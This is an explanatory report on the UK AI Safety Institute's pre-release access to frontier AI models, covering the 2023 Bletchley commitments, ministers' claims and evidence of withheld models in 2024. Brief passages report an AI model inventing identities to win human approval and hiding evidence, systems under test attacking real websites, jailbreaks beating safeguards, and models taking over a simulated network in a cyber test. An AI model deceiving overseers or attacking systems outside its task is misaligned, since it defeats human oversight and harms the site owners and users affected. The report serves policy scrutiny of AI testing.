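# Pre-release access to AI models for the UK AI Safety Institute: what was promised and what was given

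## What is pre-deployment access, and why did the UK want it?

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to use an AI model before its developer releases it. Here the tester is the AI Security Institute, a British government body called the AI Safety Institute from its launch in November 2023 until February 2025. It tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, for dangers such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of the companies that build these models are American, and the institute has no legal power to make any of them share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Ministers, companies and members of Parliament have disagreed since 2023 about what those agreements promised and whether the companies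 kept them.

### The institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree that the Taskforce could test their latest models before release. He announced the deal in June in vague terms, and his staff then had to work out what they meant.

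On 2 November 2023, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute and kept Ian Hogarth as chair. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is not a separate agency. It was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025, but its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), had already put both safety and security within its scope.

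The institute is well funded compared with similar bodies. It inherited the Taskforce's £100 million, and DSIT promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) reports that the government's pre-Budget package in October 2026 included £120 million for the institute. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives another £500 million in the Budget itself, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

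The institute is not a regulator. DSIT ruled that out in the founding paper and said the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations, which systematically assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, have no pass mark. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides whether to release the model. The institute also cannot certify that a model is safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out all risks.

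### Why test before release

Matt Clifford, an investor who served as Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the reasoning to MPs six days after it closed, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few contractors. Clifford thought that was responsible, but he did not expect the approach to work again. He argued that private companies lack the knowledge of the most extreme cyber and biological threats needed to test for them adequately. He also said OpenAI could take six months because it had no significant rival with a chat product. Once there were rivals, each month of testing would lose a company customers, and Clifford expected very strong pressure to release early.

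DSIT's founding paper also notes that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could check the results. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says developers should not be "marking their own homework".

Those arguments would justify testing at any time. Timing matters most when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Clifford described a polarised debate about publishing weights. Supporters value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents call it irreversible proliferation. On when to test, though, the opponents' point is hard to dispute, since a company cannot recall the copies if a test finds a danger after publication. A company that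 keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers can still patch it or take it down, so testing late does less harm in that case.

Early access to a closed model also gives testers a fair guide to what open models, which anyone can download, may be able to do within a year. The institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

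Critics in 2023 feared that the institute would slow innovation or repeat work that the companies already did, according to Eastern Eye. The worry about delay is partly justified, because a company that waits for results loses time, but the institute cannot make it wait. The charge of duplication now looks weak in light of tests in 2026 that Eastern Eye describes. In those tests, Anthropic's Mythos model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then tried to conceal the evidence, without being specifically told to.

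### From a chat window to the weights

When Sunak announced the deal, "access" could have meant anything from a web link to a copy of the model on a government computer. Clifford told MPs that, at a minimum, governments should be able to use a model in whatever mode the public will get. Under that rule, if the company will offer a chatbot, testers need the chatbot. If customers will be able to retrain the model, testers need to be able to retrain it too, and if anyone will be able to download it, testers need a full copy of the model.

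The shallowest form of access is a chat window, where the tester types a request and reads the answer. This is enough to learn what an ordinary user could get, what the model refuses, and whether a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") gets round the refusal. TIME reported that jailbreaks routinely defeated the safeguards in joint British and American tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude. But a refusal reveals little about what information the model could provide, and a person typing by hand can try only so many questions.

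A programming interface lets the tester's software send the prompts. The software can repeat a test thousands of times, or connect the model to tools so that it acts as an agent and carries out a long series of steps. The model still runs on the company's machines, which worried the British side because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. According to TIME, the two sides reached a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would enter nothing classified. Clifford, who called this "logging-free access", stressed a related guarantee that the testers' inputs would not feed into any later version of the model.

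The ban on classified inputs somewhat weakens the argument that only governments can do this work. Irving's solution was to ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about the first could do so for the second. That seems sound for general skills such as designing an experiment, but it is weaker where the danger lies in one particular secret fact, because nobody can check for that fact without typing something close to it. Under this arrangement, the government's specialists mainly contribute judgement about which questions to ask and which answers should cause alarm.

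For deeper access, a company can supply a version with the safeguards switched off. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters, and removing these lets testers measure what the model is able to do. The institute's Zero Energy test shows why this is useful. The model has to seize administrative control of the research systems on the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute regards the result as a lower bound, since better tools or a human guide could improve it. Some conditions favoured the models, though, as the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start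 than the test's builders intended.

Such a test does not show what a customer could do with the version on sale, so a tester needs the safeguarded version as well. The test also carries risks. Eastern Eye reports that in July 2026, 10 of 122 AI systems under evaluation at the institute attacked real websites after the testers had given them unrestricted internet access. The institute halted some of its testing and reported itself to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator.

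Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data, for example in biology or cookery. Clifford expected most of it to be harmless and commercially useful. Two days before he gave evidence, OpenAI had announced that it was making fine-tuning easier for customers. Testers who can fine-tune a model can learn whether a little extra training removes its refusals or adds a specialist skill, which prompting alone cannot show. If they fine-tune it through the company's own service, they still cannot see inside the model.

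The government needed a model's weights to run it on its own secure hardware, ask it about nuclear secrets, and study its internal workings directly. Britain asked for the weights in 2023 and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars guarding them against theft, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others, democratic or not. Officials dropped the request once they saw that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. But Irving told TIME in January 2025 that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, and that the institute, which then lacked the staff and equipment for such work, would ask again "more intensely" if it needed the weights.

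Under Clifford's rule, the companies were entitled to withhold the weights because the public was not going to get them either. But the rule does not account for thieves, who may obtain more than any customer gets, even though Clifford himself told the MPs that testing has to anticipate what a bad actor might try. It also sets no minimum level of access for a model that a company uses internally and never offers to the public.

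### How long the testers have

The length of access matters as much as its depth. In Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A team with a few days could start several runs at once and learn whether the model succeeds at an existing test. It would have little time to review what the model did, find a fault like the misconfigured router, fix it and start again.

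With several weeks of access, the institute can test how far the model could go with better tools or some fine-tuning, and whether the developer's fixes work. Building new tests takes even longer. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time the institute used it. If the institute first gets access to a new model days before launch, it can only run tests that it built with older models in mind. If those tests find a problem, the developer has almost no time to fix it without moving the launch date.

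### What counts as deployment

Deployment means making a model available to users, but companies seldom do this all at once. A new model may go first to the company's own staff, then to a few chosen customers, then to the public with a label such as "preview" or "experimental", which may be removed weeks or months later. "Before deployment" could mean before any of these steps.

The official documents of 2023 do not make clear what counts as deployment. DSIT's founding paper defines eight terms, but not deployment. Its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "deployed and/or made available to downstream users", as if one could happen without the other. The government's press release promised tests before models "launch", and Clifford spoke of tests before companies "release" them. In 2026, Eastern Eye described the institute as testing models before "wider deployment", which allows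 for a narrower deployment before the tests.

This ambiguity is part of the 2025 dispute over Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is partly about whether a public release labelled "experimental" counts as deployment. A model can also have users in one country and none in another. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute disclosed in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. If testing is meant to find dangers before strangers can exploit them, it makes sense to count a model as deployed from the day people outside the company's control can first use it, whatever its label, though no company has to accept that definition.

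### Timeline

- April 2023: Sunak and his technology secretary announce the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agree at Downing Street to early testing.
- June 2023: Sunak makes the agreement public at a technology conference in London.
- 2 November 2023: The government launches the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park, and the UK chair publishes a statement on safety testing that names the governments and companies taking part.
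- May 2024: Companies, Google among them, sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- Summer 2024: Labour wins the general election after promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models.
- August 2024: The American AI Safety Institute signs its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before deployment.
- February 2025: The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
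- Later in 2025: UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment with Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- July 2026: AI systems under test at the institute attack real websites.
- 24 September 2026: Politico reports that the White House has asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies have reviewed them.
- 11 October 2026: The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed the request, 17 days later.
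- 12 October 2026: The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirms that the institute is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- 30 November 2026: At the request of Prime Minister Andy Burnham, the institute publishes a letter to him on the growing risks of AI, and he calls for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.
- 1 December 2026: The institute reports that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy.

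## What did the companies promise in 2023?

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street on 24 May 2023, and by TIME's account all three agreed there to give access to their models. The joint statement from the meeting, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not mention access. It says the three chief executives "agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce", as the Frontier AI Taskforce was first called. That agreement is mostly about public services, since the executives agreed to work with the Taskforce "to deliver this", meaning Sunak's hopes of using AI to improve those services. The statement then describes safety as the Taskforce's own job. The group also discussed voluntary steps that the labs were considering to manage the risks, but the statement does not list any.

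The commitment became public on 12 June in Sunak's words, not the companies'. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) named the three labs and said they had "committed to give early or priority access to models", which the government would use for research and for work on safety. He expected this to improve the evaluations and to give ministers a clearer view of what the technology offered and what dangers it carried.

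The companies had "committed", but the phrase "early or priority access" left them a lot of room. Early access means that the government gets a model before the public does. Priority access can mean much less. A lab could provide it by putting civil servants at the front of the queue for a model already on sale, or by letting them send more questions than other customers. Either early or priority access would meet the commitment. Sunak also said only "models", not "all" or "new" models, and he gave no minimum period and no form of access. A week later it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

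By the autumn Sunak was describing the access as something Britain already had. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society on 26 October that the AI companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", which no other country could claim. Testing before release was still an aspiration. His "ultimate goal" was an international approach in which governments and their partners made sure AI systems were safe before release.

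Clifford's evidence to MPs a fortnight later suggests that "privileged" overstated the access. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government needed access in the form the public would have, "and that is what we are getting at the moment". The only privilege he described was the guarantee that the companies would not use the testers' inputs in later models.

### The Bletchley testing statement

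The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two documents that are easy to confuse. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general text about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller session on testing, attended by the companies and by governments he called like-minded. That session produced the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the Bletchley testing statement. Every later argument about what the companies agreed at Bletchley is about this statement.

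The document is a chair's statement, meaning that the British government wrote up the session's conclusions, and it has no signatures. It lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, followed by the "industry leaders" of ten organisations: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so the list covers nine companies, of which eight are American and one, Mistral, is French.

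Clifford, who negotiated for the government, gave three different numbers of companies in a week, which leaves it unclear who the parties to the agreement were. He told the committee that the government had invited seven companies that had already agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House, then added Mistral, because it wanted a voice for open models, and Elon Musk's company xAI. On the day of the session, Clifford posted on X about an agreement with "eight major AI companies", and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* included xAI in its list. Six days later he told the MPs that there were nine, and later in the same hearing he spoke of "seven very large corporations" having to give access to their models. xAI may have joined late, and the seven may be the White House group or a slip of the tongue.

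Governments and companies made a series of joint statements, all of which a company could make without handing anything over. In the opening sentence, they "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They then announced an objective, noted that evaluation is technically hard, acknowledged five points, welcomed the new institute and "expressed the shared ambition" of putting the outcomes into practice.

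Only one passage deals specifically with companies' duties. It gives developers a "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" and to find technical means of reducing risks. This refers to the tests that developers run on their own models. The passage includes "transparency" among the ways of testing, which could be stretched to cover showing a model to outsiders, but nothing else in the passage supports that reading.

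Governments have more to do, but their commitments are also tentative. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and "will plan to" collaborate, share results, exchange staff and work towards common methods. The firmest wording is about Britain, which "has launched" the AI Safety Institute. The institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the next wave of models, some of which companies would deploy in 2024.

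The sentence about outside testing matters most for British access. In it, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models "developed within their countries". The role therefore belongs to the government of the country where a company makes the model, which was the United States for most of the models the institute wanted to test. Google DeepMind is harder to place because it has an American parent but its headquarters are in London, and Clifford boasted to the MPs that all its research was happening there. The statement therefore gives Britain a much stronger claim over Google's models than over those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

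Other countries have a smaller role. The home government may, as appropriate, work with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Governments will also plan to share their evaluation results with countries where a company will deploy the model, if they can do so safely. Each government keeps its existing responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory. Under these terms, Britain could hope to receive American test results on an American model and kept its existing legal powers, but it gained no right of access to the model.

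Clifford described the session differently to the MPs. He said China was absent because the meeting was for countries with shared values and a history of security cooperation, and that these countries would work with "companies that operate in their jurisdictions" on quite intrusive testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both operated in Britain, so by that description Britain had as strong a claim to test their models as any other country. However, the published text uses "developed" where Clifford said "operate".

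The statement says that tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but it gives no one a duty to make this possible. It does not mention companies giving models to governments or letting governments use them, and the word "access" does not appear. It also does not specify how long before deployment testing should start or which version of the model testers should see. Under Clifford's rule that testers need whatever the public will get, Mistral and Meta, which both published their models' weights, would have had to give those weights to the government before publication. That would have been a considerable promise, and the statement does not include it.

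### What ministers said the companies had agreed

The same day, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He described it, fairly, as a partnership based on "a series of principles". He then went further and welcomed the "agreement of the companies here today to deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models.

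The testing statement contains no equivalent of that sentence. Sunak seems to have been describing a published agreement on principles and a separate one on access, for which he cited no text. He also implied that Britain already had privileged access to the models of all nine companies present, though in June he had announced it for only three of them.

Some reporters immediately questioned what the announcement meant. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, called it "light on details" and pointed out that Sunak had not explained how, if at all, it differed from the June commitment. Sunak had also not said whether governments would receive the models' weights or only a programming interface. His office did not immediately answer Perrigo's questions. UKTN (2023) could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Others took the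 announcement at face value. The news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that government officials would examine the companies' models, and it called the participating countries "signatories".

The official press release, UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), is closer to the text in places. It has governments and companies recognising that both have a crucial role in testing. But its first bullet point is that they "agree a plan for safety testing of frontier AI models". It also gives governments a role in seeing that external testing happens, but leaves out the text's limit to models developed within their own countries, so a British reader would naturally conclude that the role covered models developed anywhere. The release also quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments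 were good but would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

A week after the summit, DSIT gave the House of Commons a written account, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), which contains two versions of what the companies had agreed. In the first, they would "support" the next iteration of their models undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". This wording does not specify who would do the testing, so a company could satisfy it by hiring a contractor. In the second, the UK "welcomed commitments" from the companies present to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing", and to work in partnership with other countries' institutes. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, used the second, stronger version when she appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December.

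| Date (2023) | Who | What they said of the companies | What the Bletchley testing statement contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Sunak, closing speech | They agreed to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK has to their models | No mention of access |
| 2 November | UK Government, press release | They and the governments "agree a plan for safety testing" | Plans for governments only; the companies recognise, acknowledge and welcome |
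| 8 November | Clifford, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | They will work with governments on testing before they release their next models; "All nine of the companies signed up" | Ten organisations listed as participants, no signatures; tests "should" take place before and after deployment |
| 9 November | DSIT, written statement (UK Parliament) | They made commitments to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing" | The participants welcome the institute's creation and share an "ambition" to work together |
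| 13 December | Donelan, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | They "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" to allow testing before deployment | The companies' one specific duty is to test their own models |

Graham Stringer, an MP on the committee, told Donelan that academics at Harvard worried that a few very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan rejected this and offered the agreement as proof that the companies wanted outside scrutiny. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, replied with Mandy Rice-Davies's line that they would say that, wouldn't they, and asked whether large companies might welcome rules that kept smaller rivals out.

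Donelan also presented the agreement as a way to act in time without legislation. She expected the next models within about six months, and a British law takes about a year to pass.

### Whether anyone was bound

Clifford, who had helped to negotiate the agreement, gave the clearest account of its force. Dawn Butler, another MP on the committee, asked him whether the developers at the summit had agreed to give full access to their models. He told her the statement from the second day showed that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing" for extreme national security risks, but the statement does not contain those words.

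Butler suggested that the companies could still control the access. Clifford agreed that the deal was "a non-binding agreement between the parties", not a law, and said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government's position was that they were entering into the deal in good faith, and that it continued work begun over the summer.

He was more positive about that summer work, saying the government had started to negotiate formal access agreements with the three labs that Sunak had named in June. The agreements were "hugely complex", because the companies had commercial secrets, intellectual property and security to protect. Unlike the Bletchley statement, such a contract could have bound a lab for as long as it ran. But five months after Sunak had announced the commitment, the two sides were still working out its written terms.

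At the end of 2023 Britain's contracts with three companies were still unfinished, but the institute must already have had some access to existing models. Clifford spoke in the same hearing of "the agreements that we have" with companies on logging, and Donelan said in December that the institute had already evaluated some existing models. It had not yet tested any of the next generation, which the Bletchley session was about. Donelan said those models were not ready.

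Clifford's evidence does not make clear what the contracts would require. They could have obliged a lab to hand over every new model by a certain date, or only set the terms on which civil servants could use whatever the lab chose to share. This difference matters more than anything in the speeches for judging whether a company later broke its word. Clifford mentioned no contracts with the other six companies.

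### A promise, or a shared aim?

One reading is that the companies promised to let the institute test their models before release, and the British government put that promise into diplomatic language. The ministers' statements support this reading. The written statement of 9 November supports it most strongly, because DSIT chose its words for the parliamentary record a week after the event. The institute (AISI) later took the same view. Its fourth progress report referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before deployment.

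The statement gives this reading some support. In it, the companies, as participants, welcomed an institute whose first milestone was to be ready for the models of 2024. They also highlighted the benefits of outside evaluation of frontier systems "before they are deployed". Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company lets them. A developer that put its name to the statement and then refused every request would be acting against its sense, even if it didn't violate its exact wording.

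Refusing every request is an extreme case, though. A company that let American officials test its model, or paid a private firm to do it, could fairly claim to have supported outside evaluation before deployment, and the statement's wording would support that claim. The institute's milestone also concerns its own readiness, which it could have achieved without any company's help.

The companies' own statements that day do little to support what the ministers said. The UK government's release announcing the institute's launch included comments from seven of the nine companies, all except Mistral and xAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to working with the institute. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was excited to see it launch. Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with developing benchmarks. Amazon and Microsoft said they were "committed" to collaboration and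 support. None of the seven mentioned giving the institute a model. This is weak evidence, because comments in a press release are mostly courtesy, but if nine rivals had just agreed to show a government their unreleased products, one might expect at least one to take some credit for it.

The other reading, that Bletchley recorded only a shared aim, fits the text far better and explains why Clifford could call the agreement non-binding. It also fits the institute's founding paper. There the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the exchange of information with companies as voluntary, and listed a clear process for companies to disclose information about their systems among the things the institute might help to set up.

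The view that the companies agreed only to an aim is too dismissive as an account of the whole year. In June, Sunak said that three named companies had "committed" to something, and companies that had agreed only to an aim would have had no reason to spend months negotiating contracts for access.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had almost certainly promised the British government some form of access, although the only public wording was Sunak's, which allowed for "priority" access instead of early access. For Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, the only evidence of a promise to Britain is what ministers and Clifford said about a closed session. Their accounts may well be accurate, since people do make promises in meetings that nobody writes down. But the written record of the meeting does not contain the promise, even though the government controlled the drafting.

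It is unclear for all nine how long the promise was meant to last. The statement covers "the next generation" of models, and Clifford told the MPs that he meant the ones expected in 2024. He hoped that any company working close enough to the frontier would in time be party to "that agreement or something like it", but he was leaving his post two days later and said this would be work for other people. Nobody specified whether the companies would have to give the same access to the generation after next. The commitments that companies signed at Seoul in May 2024 are separate and have their own wording.

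If a company later kept a model from the institute, a critic would have a stronger case against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind than against Meta or Mistral. The Prime Minister had named the first three when he announced their commitment, so the critic could cite it and ask to see the contract. For Meta and Mistral, the critic had only the government's word that they had promised anything, and either company could reply by quoting the government's own statement.

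## Did developers withhold their models in 2024?

By the end of April 2024, Google DeepMind had let the institute test at least one model before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta probably had not. Much of the evidence about those three comes from a Politico report that month, which relied on unnamed sources and was challenged at the time. Its main claim still fits most of what the companies and the institute disclosed later. It is harder to tell whether a company refused, stalled, or never received a request for a particular model.

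### February: the institute starts testing and companies ask for terms

On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He presented this as putting Bletchley into practice, although the Bletchley testing statement does not promise access. The tests would cover misuse, effects on individuals and society, semi-autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. The institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

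Hogarth did not name the companies or give the number of models. The next day the trade association techUK seemed to name two of the companies in a summary, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), which said the institute had begun testing for "companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". If so, Anthropic was already cooperating a month before it released Claude 3, and Politico was wrong about the company.

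The original update does not support this. It mentions DeepMind only when introducing two new research directors, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked there, and Chris Summerfield, who had collaborated with it. It does not mention Anthropic. techUK may have heard about Anthropic from someone at the institute, but it cites nobody. Its sentence also says the two companies agreed to testing at the summit, so techUK may have named them only because they were well-known participants. On its own, the summary is not good evidence that the institute had tested an Anthropic model.

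In the same week, the Financial Times reported that the companies were unhappy with the process. Gale (2024) summarised the report for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, and they urged the institute to work faster. People close to the companies pointed out that the firms had no legal duty to change a product or delay its release because of a test.

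Hogarth replied on LinkedIn, repeating that companies had agreed to government testing before release. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was under way, that the institute would share its findings "as appropriate", and that the government expected developers to deal with any risks before launch. The spokesperson also described access as something companies had "signed up to" at the summit, though they had signed nothing there. Neither Hogarth nor the spokesperson said how long the tests would take. The government did not say what would follow a bad result, beyond expecting developers to deal with the risks. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment, according to MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

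These complaints show that three months after Bletchley the two sides had not settled the basic terms, or at least that the companies thought so. They are not evidence of refusal, because a company that asks how long a test will take is at least considering it, and a company with a launch date needs to know whether to allow days or months.

The institute also had limited capacity. It acknowledged that month that it could not test "all released models" and would concentrate on the most advanced, The Guardian reported in an interview with Marc Warner, the head of Faculty AI. Warner, whose company had contracts to help the institute with testing, warned that trying to test everything would create a backlog. He wanted the institute to set standards that other governments and companies could test to. Such standards would also create more work for firms like his, but the concern about capacity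 was real. With so few researchers, the institute might have left a model untested even if no company had withheld it.

### One model or several?

In March the government claimed more than Hogarth had. According to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), the Chancellor confirmed that the institute had carried out the world's first government evaluations of frontier models "before and after release". This could easily be read to mean that the institute had tested several models before launch.

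In May, AISI described the same Budget announcement as covering tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed". Both versions can be true if the institute had tested one model before release and others afterwards. The May version is more reliable on how many models were tested before release, since the institute was listing its achievements and had no reason to understate them. AISI promised to share more later about the companies' part in pre-release testing, but named no company in connection with it.

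The model was almost certainly Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the institute had tested it before its public launch, and two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known. TIME presented this as news in January 2025. But a short item on the Financial Times report, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, had already named Gemini Ultra in February 2024 as an unreleased model the institute had access to.

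The institute published its first results in May, but they do not show which developers gave early access. It identified the five models by colour instead of name, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had been given the latest versions. AISI did disclose that all five were publicly available when it tested them in April, so the tests required no special cooperation from the developers.

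### Politico's report

Politico reported in April that the companies had not delivered the access Sunak had announced. According to a summary of the article in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it first.

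Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should have to comply only with American regulations. Unnamed people at the labs said that testing might leak intellectual property and slow down releases. The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

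The history of the talks partly supports Clark's explanation. In 2023 the two sides spent months negotiating the form of access, with no established arrangement to copy. But Google DeepMind provided access by February, and Anthropic itself did so by June. The difficulty could therefore explain a delay, but it did not make testing impossible.

Meta in effect argued that it should answer to Washington instead of London. The Bletchley wording partly supports Meta, because it gives the country where a company develops a model the role of ensuring that outside tests happen. The Center for AI Safety objected that the United States had agreed to work with Britain on testing. The UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) describes an agreement of 1 April under which the two countries' institutes would share information, exchange staff and develop tests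 together. Meta could have replied that American testers could then do the work and share their findings with Britain.

That reply would have been stronger if American testers had been ready to test the models. The American institute did not sign its agreements for early access until August 2024, and TIME names only OpenAI and Anthropic as parties. When Meta declined a British test in April, there was no known American test to replace it. Testing after release would also have been less useful for Meta's models than for other companies', because Meta published its models' weights.

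The worry about intellectual property is weaker than it sounds, because the government had dropped its request for the weights in 2023 and testers who send questions through an interface cannot copy the model. But testers do learn what an unreleased product can do and roughly when it will launch. A competitor would like to know this, so a company might reasonably want assurances about leaks. The worry about speed is more believable, because Clifford had predicted this pressure once companies had serious rivals.

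### How far to trust the report

Politico's central claim came from unnamed people. A commentator who follows the AI companies wrote in an online discussion that people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had told him privately that the article was "very wrong". They said that DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models before deployment, and that they could say little more because information about unreleased models is secret.

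This testimony is also anonymous, and it reached the public through one person who named neither the lab nor the model. The institute and the lab would both have looked better if Politico was wrong, but they were also the most likely to know what companies had shared.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company could have released its last model without a test but already been sharing its next one when the article appeared. Its staff would then have thought the article unfair but been unable to explain why. Anthropic fits this pattern best. It released Claude 3 in March, and in June it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute had tested in advance. If Anthropic had begun sharing that model, or arranging to share it, by late April, then Politico was right about Claude 3 and the commentator's sources were right that DeepMind was no longer alone.

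Anthropic's own documents weakly support the same conclusion. The section on release decisions in *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes the company's attempts to provoke bad behaviour from the model, its gradual rollout and its monitoring, but no government test. Companies do not have to report such tests. But Anthropic announced the British test of its next model three months later, so its silence in March makes it a little more likely that there was no test to announce.

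The best outside support came on 21 June from *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The institute confirmed to MLex that it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. Hersey understood that this was only the second model any company had submitted since the institute's creation, and that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had submitted one. This is consistent with the single model the institute had mentioned in May and, like Politico's reporting, leaves out OpenAI and Meta. However, Hersey gives no source for the count and may have relied partly on the earlier reporting.

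In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London think tank, wrote in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers had failed to provide "the requested pre-release access". It attributed this to "recent reporting" and did not name the three. It listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to give access, while Politico's account has Meta instead of Microsoft. "Requested" would mean that the AI Safety Institute had asked for access and the companies had not complied, but the think tank offers no separate evidence for this, so its paper is not a useful check on Politico on this point.

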